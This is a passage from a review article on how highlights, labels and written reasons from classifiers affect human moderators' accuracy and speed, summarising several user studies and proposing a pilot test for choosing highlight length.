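The abstracts came from systematic literature reviews, in which researchers screen hundreds of papers for relevance. Other workers had highlighted 2,722 passages to justify their own answers, and two researchers rated how useful each passage was. Ramírez and colleagues then set up four conditions in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights and the rest had irrelevant or misleading ones.

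A fifth condition merged the highlights of several people. It marked every word that at least a third of them chose, with a stronger color for words that more people chose and bold for words whose share stood out. A control group saw no highlights. In total, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgments. The table compares the median worker in the control group with the median worker in selected highlight conditions.

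| Question | Accuracy, no highlights | Accuracy, 100% useful | Seconds, no highlights | Seconds, fastest highlight condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 0.67 | 0.78 | 12.8 | 12.4 (merged) |
| Social technology | 0.67 | 0.67 | 32.5 | 18.5 (0% useful) |
| Book review | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15.6 | 9.5 (100% useful) |

Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy on any question. For older adults, the differences among the conditions were not significant (p = 0.51), although the gain looks large. Poor highlights sometimes reduced accuracy. For book reviews, people were less accurate when only 33% of the highlights were useful than in any other condition. For social technology, the only significant difference was between 100% and 0% useful highlights.

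When all the highlights were useful, people decided significantly faster than the control group on social technology and book reviews. People were also faster when none of the highlights were useful than when 33% were. Ramírez and colleagues think that people who saw only poor highlights learned to ignore them, while those who saw a mixture kept checking them. Workers with highlights made fewer mistakes as they progressed through the task, but workers without highlights did not.

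Highlights also saved substantial time in more demanding work. In a second experiment, workers screened long abstracts for social technology, and 83% of the highlights were useful. With six abstracts on a page instead of three, highlights cut the median time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. In a version with twice as many pages, they cut it by 34%. Median accuracy stayed at 0.67 throughout. However, only 23% of the workers assigned to the longer pages without highlights took the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights, so the two groups may have differed in commitment.

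Machine-made highlights were less useful. Ramírez and colleagues tested two programs that summarize a text by extracting sentences and one that finds a passage to answer a question. Only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the program and the question. None of the programs improved accuracy. All of them saved time on the social technology question, but none did on the other two. For book reviews, workers were faster only when the researchers removed the highlights that weren't useful. The programs date from 2018 and 2019, so their low quality is weak evidence about current models.

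The summarizers highlighted only the top-ranked sentence. The researchers also ran a pilot with the top three sentences, which would have tested length directly, but the paper reports no results from it. They found that highlight length helped predict how people performed. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) published the individual judgments along with the highlights in *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting*, so other researchers could examine this relationship.

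### What "too short" means

The two studies tested different things. When the rest of the text is hidden, a highlight is too short if a reader cannot reach the right answer from it. This is like the sufficiency test, with a person in place of the classifier. When the text is visible, a reader can get missing context from the surrounding words. A highlight is then too short if the reader overlooks evidence outside it, or takes so long to find it that the highlight saves no time.

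The example comment shows how the two standards can conflict. A reader who sees only the keyword highlight, "clown", cannot tell whether it is an insult or a remark about a party, so the highlight is too short on its own, but a glance at "You are a" in the full comment makes the meaning clear. The partial highlight, "You are a clown", is enough to justify removing the comment, so it would do well with the rest hidden. When the whole comment is visible, however, it may lead a moderator to miss the closing insult. A test that hides the unmarked text cannot detect this problem and would tend to favor highlights that contain one strong piece of evidence.

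The 40% figure from film reviews is an estimate of how many words people need when they can see no others. It isn't a target for moderation, because most moderators will have the full comment in front of them and because film reviews often mix praise, criticism and plot.

How much people read outside the highlight probably depends on the task. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) describes an earlier study in which readers also looked at important words that weren't highlighted. Readers in Ramírez and colleagues' experiments may have relied more on the highlights as documents grew longer. Long documents were more than three times the length of short ones, but added only one to five seconds to a decision. A highlight that leaves out evidence is therefore likely to do more harm in a long post than in a short comment, where readers see all the text anyway.

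### How people interpret marked words

Two highlights of the same length can also give different impressions. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd-workers 150 short review sentences each. Every word was shaded red, and a darker shade meant the word was more important to the model. The workers rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the shades at random, so any consistent pattern unrelated to the shade came from the readers.

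The shade had by far the strongest effect on ratings, as it should. At the same shade, people rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters. Schuff and colleagues suggest this is because longer words have a larger colored area. People also gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and higher ratings to words that expressed strong feelings. Some people's comments showed that they were mixing their own opinion of a word's importance with its importance to the model. The word-length effect appeared again in German, and in a study that used real importance scores instead of random ones.

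Replacing the colors with a bar chart removed the effect of word length, because each word's bar has the same width, but most of the other distortions remained. Adjusting the colors to compensate for the expected errors stopped ratings from drifting over the session, but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

The shading of neighboring words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 crowd-workers to rate words in Wikipedia sentences. In the experiment with random shades, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people treat "New York" as a unit. A dark word made an unrelated neighbor seem less important by contrast. With real importance scores, neighboring words again influenced people, but in a somewhat different pattern. The researchers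 regard their study as proof that such effects exist, not as a guide to their size in other settings.

These findings support marking whole phrases in one color. If "You", "are", "a" and "clown" each have a different shade, a reader has to combine four signals that affect one another. A single block of color presents the insult as one piece of evidence. Some distortion remains, because a long insult still covers more area than a short one. The studies measured how important people thought a word was, not whether they made better decisions.

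Highlighting a whole phrase can mislead when the classifier relied on only one word of it. For a developer looking for faults, highlighting all of "Muslims are welcome here" would hide that "Muslims" alone led the classifier to label the sentence hate speech. This matters much less to a moderator who wants to find insults.

### Length experiments since 2025

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also suggests that whether an explanation marks words or sentences matters at least as much as how many it marks. Hong and Roth tested explanations that named the one, two or three most influential words or sentences in a passage. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger model then predicted each small model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation.

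Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by an average of 13.8 percentage points, and naming three raised it by 16.9. Naming individual words made almost no difference, even when three were named, and adding influential words to the sentences made the explanations less helpful. These results may not apply to moderators, because the reader was a language model and the task was answering questions. However, they suggest that lengthening a keyword list is a poor substitute for marking a passage.

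People may still say they prefer shorter explanations. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports an experiment on software agents that coordinate their choices, such as when to schedule a meeting. Its 130 participants clearly preferred shorter explanations, and the preference was stronger when the alternative was twice as long than when it was 1.5 times as long. The experiment measured preference, and its task was very different from text classification. In Naveed and colleagues' study of fake reviews, most participants disliked highlighted words, although a few valued them for quick reading.

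Another option is to reveal the marked words gradually. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), people judged news items before and after seeing a model's advice. When the advice was wrong, about 61% of final answers agreed with it, whether people saw only the prediction or also saw all the highlights at once. People changed their answers toward wrong advice less often when the highlights appeared one after another, but the statistical evidence for this was limited.

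### Simpler explanations and better classifiers

A developer may be tempted to prefer classifiers whose decisions depend on only a few words. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop poster, give reasons for caution. They measure simplicity with entropy, which is low when a few words have most of the importance:

S = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is word i's share of the total importance. If all the marked words have equal shares, S is the base-2 logarithm of the number of marked words. In the example comment, S would then be 0 for the keyword highlight, 2 for the four-word partial highlight and about 3.6 for the 12-word full highlight.

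Sinha and colleagues compared explanations from 24 versions of BERT on four datasets, including HateXplain. On all four, the best classifier's explanations had higher entropy than the worst classifier's, so they were less simple. The difference ranged from 0.30 standard deviations for HateXplain to 0.74 for a set of film review sentences.

They also correlated entropy with the model's probability for a label, apparently across individual texts, and the results complicate this. Higher probabilities tended to go with simpler explanations on three datasets, including HateXplain, but with more complex ones on the film review sentences. Both findings can be true if better classifiers use more of the text overall, but each classifier needs fewer words for easy cases.

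People's preference for simplicity was also modest. Three annotators compared pairs of explanations, and their judgments of which was simpler correlated at only 0.27 with their judgments of which was easier to make sense of. A developer who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one may find that the old highlight length no longer fits.

### Choosing a length by pilot test

No published figure can settle the right length for a particular site, but an operator can find a reasonable one with a pilot test:

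1. **Choose the unit and a few maximum lengths.** For moderation, these could be one passage, up to three passages and every passage the classifier relies on. Each setting should allow an empty highlight.
2. **Add two controls.** One group sees the prediction without a highlight. Another sees random passages, which serve the same purpose as the random words in Lai and Tan's experiment.
3. **Select the comments.** As in a comparison of styles, about half should be ones the classifier got wrong, and many should contain several insults. Long posts need a separate analysis.
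4. **Show the comments as moderators will see them.** If the live site displays the full text, the pilot should too.
5. **Rotate the settings.** Each moderator should see every comment only once, and should have some practice before the measurements begin.
6. **Record the results separately.** The main measures are accuracy when the classifier is right, accuracy when it is wrong, the share of insults missed and the time per comment.
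7. **Set the acceptable loss in advance.** The operator then picks the fastest setting that stays within it.

The random passages should match the real ones in both length and position. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) reports that the sentences readers mark tend to be longer than average and to come early in a text. In simulated data with no real effect, a comparison that controlled only for position still found an effect in 20% to 36% of cases, instead of the expected 2.5%.

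Suppose a pilot produces these invented results, and the operator will accept a loss of at most 5 percentage points, compared with no highlight, in both accuracy on the classifier's errors and the share of insults found.

| Highlight | Correct when classifier is right | Correct when classifier is wrong | Insults missed | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 60% | 15% | 14 |
| One passage | 88% | 52% | 30% | 9 |
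| Up to three passages | 88% | 60% | 14% | 10 |
| Every passage | 88% | 60% | 13% | 12 |

The operator should choose to mark up to three passages. Marking only one is slightly faster, but it makes people worse at catching errors and doubles the share of insults they miss. Overall accuracy would not show this. If the classifier is right about 90% of ordinary comments, people would be right 84.4% of the time with one passage marked and 82.5% with no highlight.

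The pilot has to be fairly large to support such a choice. If people judge 60% of the misclassified comments correctly, a 95% interval of plus or minus 4 points requires about 600 judgments of them for each setting. Estimating the difference between two settings with the same precision requires twice as many for each. In practice both numbers are higher, because judgments by the same moderator or about the same comment tend to be alike. A small site could compare only two settings, such as one passage and every passage, and repeat the test when it changes its classifier.

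## Adding labels or reasons to the marked words

A highlight of any length shows where the evidence is but not why it counts as evidence. Moderators who see "You are a clown" in red can easily work out the reason. The reason is harder to identify for "Immigrants are parasites", because a site may have a special rule against comparing people to animals, and the red marking doesn't show which rule applies. A developer can add the reason as a label on the marked words, such as "dehumanizing comparison", or as a sentence about what the comment implies.

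### Phrases that express intent and mentions of groups

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of marks on hate speech. Intent marks cover phrases that express derogation, a threat, incitement to a hate crime, a negative comparison between groups or general animosity. Group marks cover words that refer to a social group, whether neutrally or with a slur. In "immigrants are parasites", an intent mark would cover "are parasites" and a group mark "immigrants".

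The researchers recruited 100 people through Clickworker, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged whether about 63 posts were hate speech. The posts came from a collection that includes both open and indirect hatred. The table shows the results for the seven settings.

| What people saw with the text | People's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness of marks (1–5) |
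|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.70 | 27.0 | – |
| Intent marks | 0.79 | 0.70 | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random marks (control for intent) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group marks | 0.68 | 0.64 | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random marks (control for groups) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's probability | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31.8 | – |
| Random probability | 0.67 | 0.70 | 33.7 | – |

Intent marks raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over plain text, while group marks raised it by only 1. If each setting received about 900 of the roughly 6,300 judgments, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points, or somewhat more because each person made many judgments. The gain from intent marks is much larger than that. People were fastest with plain text and slowest with random marks, perhaps because they tried to make sense of the random marks.

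The 2020 toxicity experiment had a null result, and this is the closest later evidence on whether marking a meaningful phrase helps more than marking a telltale word. Group marks resemble keyword highlights because a group mention is often a single word, such as "muslim", that also has a high weight in simple classifiers. Intent phrases are more like the passages in a full or partial highlight.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning, because the two kinds of marks differ in other ways too. Intent phrases are probably longer, and people may also have seen the name of the intent. The appendix describes the texts with intent phrases as annotated with tags that clarify the intent, but for the controls it mentions only random highlighted words. Some of the gain could therefore come from seeing a label such as "threat".

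An intent mark also nearly reveals the answer, because a phrase tagged as a threat or derogation implies that the post is hateful, whereas a group name can appear in a harmless post too. People could therefore have done well by labeling every post with an intent mark as hate speech. Carvallo and colleagues do not report how accurate that rule would have been, or how well people did when the marks were wrong.

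The choice of posts may have favored the marks too. Five senior moderators picked posts from the tagged collection, and the experiment used only those that at least four of them agreed on. This would tend to remove ambiguous posts, and possibly posts with poor tags. The classifier was less accurate in the group setting (0.64) than in the others (0.70). If this is because the posts in that setting were harder, the comparison understates the value of group marks.

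Finally, the marks may not explain the classifier's decisions. GPT-4o tagged a set of training posts, a second model learned from these posts to tag new ones, and a third model classified the tagged text. This classifier could use the tags but didn't have to. On this collection, intent tags raised its F1 from 0.73 to 0.79, while group tags lowered it to 0.61. Intent tags helped both people and the classifier, which suggests that they carry information about whether a post is hateful.

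### Labels for professional moderators

Calabrese and colleagues worked with 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one. A generic explanation described the rule the post appeared to break. A structured explanation marked passages in the post and labeled the role of each. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" would be labeled "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" would be labeled "dehumanizing comparison".

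The moderators took about 18 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, the 7.4% reduction mentioned earlier, while generic ones changed the time by only 0.02 seconds. The effect of structured explanations varied widely between people. Nine moderators became significantly faster, three became slower and 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had started with the structured explanations, when they were still getting used to posts unlike those they normally review.

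Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even though some explanations were wrong. The researchers took human-made explanations from an existing dataset, because the best model available for producing them had an F1 of only 0.53. They then added errors to imitate a model's output. In each set of 800 posts, 80 were harmless but came with an explanation of why they supposedly broke the rules, and another 80 were hateful but came with the wrong explanation.

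Only the harmless posts test whether moderators follow bad advice, because "violation" is still the correct answer for a hateful post with a wrong explanation. Accuracy on the harmless posts did not fall significantly, but these moderators knew their rules well, and newly hired ones might be easier to mislead.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations, and 60% said they had used them consistently, compared with 8% for the generic ones. Their main criticisms were that some explanations were inaccurate and that moderators sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. The second criticism is partly reassuring, because a moderator who reads the whole post is less likely to miss an unmarked insult.

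The experiment did not include passages that were marked but unlabeled, so the time saving could come from the marks, the labels or both. The generic explanations, which were similar to a label without marks, saved no time, but they were much longer than a label. A better test would show comparable posts in four versions: plain, with marks only, with a short label only, and with both.

### Marked words that look irrelevant

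Labels help when the marked words are clearly related to the decision, but classifiers also rely on some words that seem unrelated to it or even seem to be evidence against it. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) studies such words in Amazon reviews. In their logistic regression classifiers, "problems" can be evidence of a positive review because buyers write "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" is evidence of a negative review because buyers mostly mention it when a part doesn't fit.

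The researchers built three tools to explain the marked words. The first was a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. The second showed sample reviews of both kinds. The third showed common phrases around the word. A program found these phrases by adding neighboring words until a language model gave the phrase at least an 80% probability of expressing the relevant sentiment. It then chose frequent phrases that differed from one another.

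In one experiment, each of 300 people, divided into six groups, saw four puzzling words. They had to decide which sentiment each word predicted and whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence. Without any tools, people got the sentiment right 50% of the time and both answers right 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

The pie chart alone made people more accurate, which is unsurprising because it shows the answer. But it did not significantly improve how well they felt they understood the classifier or how much they trusted it. People did best with the pie chart and either sample reviews or common phrases. These combinations also improved their ratings of understanding, helpfulness and trust.

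Qu and colleagues included only words that made the classifier more accurate, so the classifier was always right to treat them as strong evidence. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tools help people reject a bad word, such as "Posting" in the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to recognize atheism. A tool that made every marked word seem reasonable would hinder a developer looking for faults.

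The tools explain a word's role across the training data, which suits keyword highlights. They are less suitable for context-sensitive highlights, where the reader wants to know why the word mattered in this text.

An operator could explain only the words likely to puzzle readers. Qu and colleagues also asked people which sentiment they expected each of 600 words to convey, and a language model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers. A program could use such estimates to choose which words to explain.

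### Reasons for what a comment implies

Some comments have no words worth marking because the hostility is in the message as a whole. *BiasX* gives the example of someone telling a woman to let one of the boys carry something because it is too heavy for her. A highlight could cover the whole remark, but a reader who had missed the insult would still not see it. A written reason can state the implication that women are physically weak.

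The researchers tested such reasons with 454 crowd-workers, who each judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic, usually because they contained swearing. For each post, the workers chose one of four actions, from allowing it to blocking it. Some workers had no help, some saw only the name of the group the post targeted, some saw reasons written by two of the researchers, and some saw reasons from GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's.

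The expert-written reasons raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on the harmless posts that looked toxic. The machine-written reasons raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, for which 60% of those reasons were correct. One post was a joke that a dating site and a family history site are the same in Alabama. GPT-3.5's reason left out the implication about incest and described the post as a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of people who saw this reason judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no help.

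The result for expert-written reasons is probably close to the most this kind of help can achieve. The reasons were always correct, and many, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate", practically gave the verdict, so people could improve simply by following them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct reasons help on hard posts, but weak evidence that people can tell good reasons from bad ones.

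Naming only the targeted group barely improved accuracy but added about four seconds per post, almost as much as giving a full reason did. More people found the task mentally demanding with the group name alone (56%) than with a full reason (41%). Carvallo and colleagues' group marks had a similarly small effect on accuracy. In both cases, people learned who a post was about but had to work out for themselves whether it was hostile.

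A full reason takes an extra four to five seconds, which is a lot to add to every post. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes an approach in which language models handle easy cases quickly and provide careful reasons only for hard ones, such as posts that depend on cultural context or have unclear intent. However, this requires a classifier to recognize which cases are hard, and a subtle insult that it classifies as harmless with high confidence may never reach a moderator.

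### Wrong reasons and arguments for both sides

A wrong reason can be more persuasive than a wrong highlight because it presents an argument. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) reports that GPT-3's reasons could lead people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. People had rated the reasons as fluent, informative and logically sound, so high ratings did not rule out misleading reasons. Showing people one reason why a tweet was hateful and another why it was not could reduce the risk.

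Reasons in more recent work also get good ratings. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations from Claude and Llama models. Average scores were around 4 out of 5 or higher in English and French, and lower in Greek. Some annotators said the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. This exaggeration could matter a great deal to a moderator choosing between a warning and a ban, but the ratings do not measure its effect on decisions.

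In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested arguments for both sides in a larger experiment. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. The researchers asked 450 people in Germany to report posts on a mock social network and choose which provision of German law each one broke. One group had no AI help, another saw a single recommended provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another.

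| Help from the AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

People who saw arguments for both sides were far better at resisting the AI's errors, even though the misleading version gave the wrong provision the stronger arguments. Their lower accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Even if that loss is real, a rough calculation favors showing both sides unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time:

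gain when wrong × share wrong = loss when right × share right

28.0 × (1 − r) = 4.7 × r, so r ≈ 0.86

Here r is the share of cases in which the AI is right. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time. The calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to an AI that was usually right, but they might well become less careful.

The arguments also took longer to use. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments for both sides and 204 seconds with a single recommendation. A user who files an occasional report may accept the extra time, but Snapchat's moderators spent about 18 seconds on a whole post. For moderators, arguments on both sides are more realistic for appeals and other difficult cases than for the ordinary queue.

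The single recommendation was most harmful when the AI chose a provision that was wrong but closely related to the right one. People found it easier to reject a provision unrelated to the post. A test that uses only obvious errors would therefore make written reasons look safer than they are.

Neither kind of help significantly improved the reasons people wrote in their own reports. Choosing the right provision and explaining the choice seem to be separate skills, so a site that wants moderators to give comment authors better reasons would need to test directly whether the reasons improve.

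### Reasons that add to what the reader already has

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) combines a label, a short excerpt from the text and a one-sentence reason. The system looks for evidence missing from an existing judgment rather than explaining that judgment. It starts with a list of possible signals, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", and estimates how much each would improve the best possible decision by someone who already knows the judgment. A language model then learns to report the smallest set of signals that gives the greatest improvement, or no signals if none would help.

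This explanation only has to be sufficient when combined with what the reader already knows, unlike Lei and colleagues' minimal highlight, which has to be sufficient by itself. If a moderator already knows that a colleague flagged the first insult in the example comment, the useful excerpt is the second insult.

In the experiment, 232 people each read 28 conversations with a chatbot and decided whether its last reply was toxic. They always saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. The correct answer was the majority verdict of all annotators. With no further help, people were right 49.8% of the time. The labels, excerpts and reasons raised this to 60.9%. Accuracy was 48.2% with a bare verdict from another model, and 48.0% with general descriptions of the text, such as whether it contained explicit insults.

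The gain is large, but the starting point is surprisingly low. In the researchers' test data, the verdict people saw matched the majority 84.7% of the time. Unless the conversations in the experiment were much harder, people would have done better by copying that verdict than they did with any of the help. The benefit also varied considerably from person to person. Because the label, excerpt and reason always appeared together, the experiment doesn't show which of them people needed.

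### When a list of reasons is complete

Like highlights, written reasons can give just enough to justify the decision or cover everything. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, argue that one good reason is enough to call a text toxic, because a single violation makes it toxic, but that a verdict of "not toxic" needs all its reasons. If a model calls a comment harmless because it contains no insults and no threats, an explanation that omits either reason fails to rule out that kind of harm.

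The researchers tested whether language models follow this logic. They first asked a model whether a text was toxic and why. Then they showed it the text with its own list of reasons and asked whether it needed more reasons. If the verdict was "toxic", they asked whether each reason was enough by itself. If the verdict was "not toxic", they removed one reason at a time and asked whether the rest were enough.

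They tested three Llama models and one Ministral model on five datasets. The largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, confirmed its full list in more than 90% of cases. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was much less consistent. It rated its list sufficient in about 40% to 60% of cases but then gave more reasons at least 80% of the time.

All four models had trouble with single reasons. The score for this part of the test is:

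reason sufficiency = w × c × (1 − i)

The weight w is 1 if the model rates the reason as enough, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0.1 if it rates the reason as not enough. The value c is the model's confidence in that rating, and i is higher when the model adds new reasons with high confidence. Suppose a model rates "it calls the reader a clown" as enough, with a confidence of 0.6. The score is 0.6 if it adds no further reasons and 0.36 if it adds some with an i of 0.4. If it rates the reason as not enough with the same confidence and adds the same reasons, the score is 0.036.

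The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged about 0.36, and the 70-billion-parameter one about 0.10. So the largest model was the most consistent about its whole list, but it usually answered that one of its reasons alone would not be enough. The other two models scored about 0.04, partly because they often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

A low score isn't always a fault. The test assumes that every reason describes a violation, but a model may list "uses profanity" as one of several reasons, and many sites allow profanity. Some sites tolerate a single mild insult and remove a comment only if it contains several. On such a site, a model's answer that one reason is not enough may be correct.

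The test also measures consistency, not whether the explanation covers all the evidence. A model could call the example comment toxic because it contains "You are a clown", stay consistent with that reason and get a perfect score without mentioning the closing insult. For the comment's author, that explanation would be no better than a partial highlight.

*HateXScore* (2026) proposes other checks, including whether a reason quotes relevant text, whether that text influences the prediction and whether the reason names the right target group. Three experts with moderation experience assessed 600 explanations from GPT-4o to see how well the automatic scores matched human judgment. These checks can catch a reason that has little connection to the text, but a reason that quotes only one of two insults could still pass.

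A developer can look for missing evidence by requiring each reason to quote the passage it refers to, then running the comprehensiveness test on the quoted passages. The test works less well for comments whose hostility is only implied. The reason may have to quote the whole comment, and removing the quoted words would then leave no text to test.
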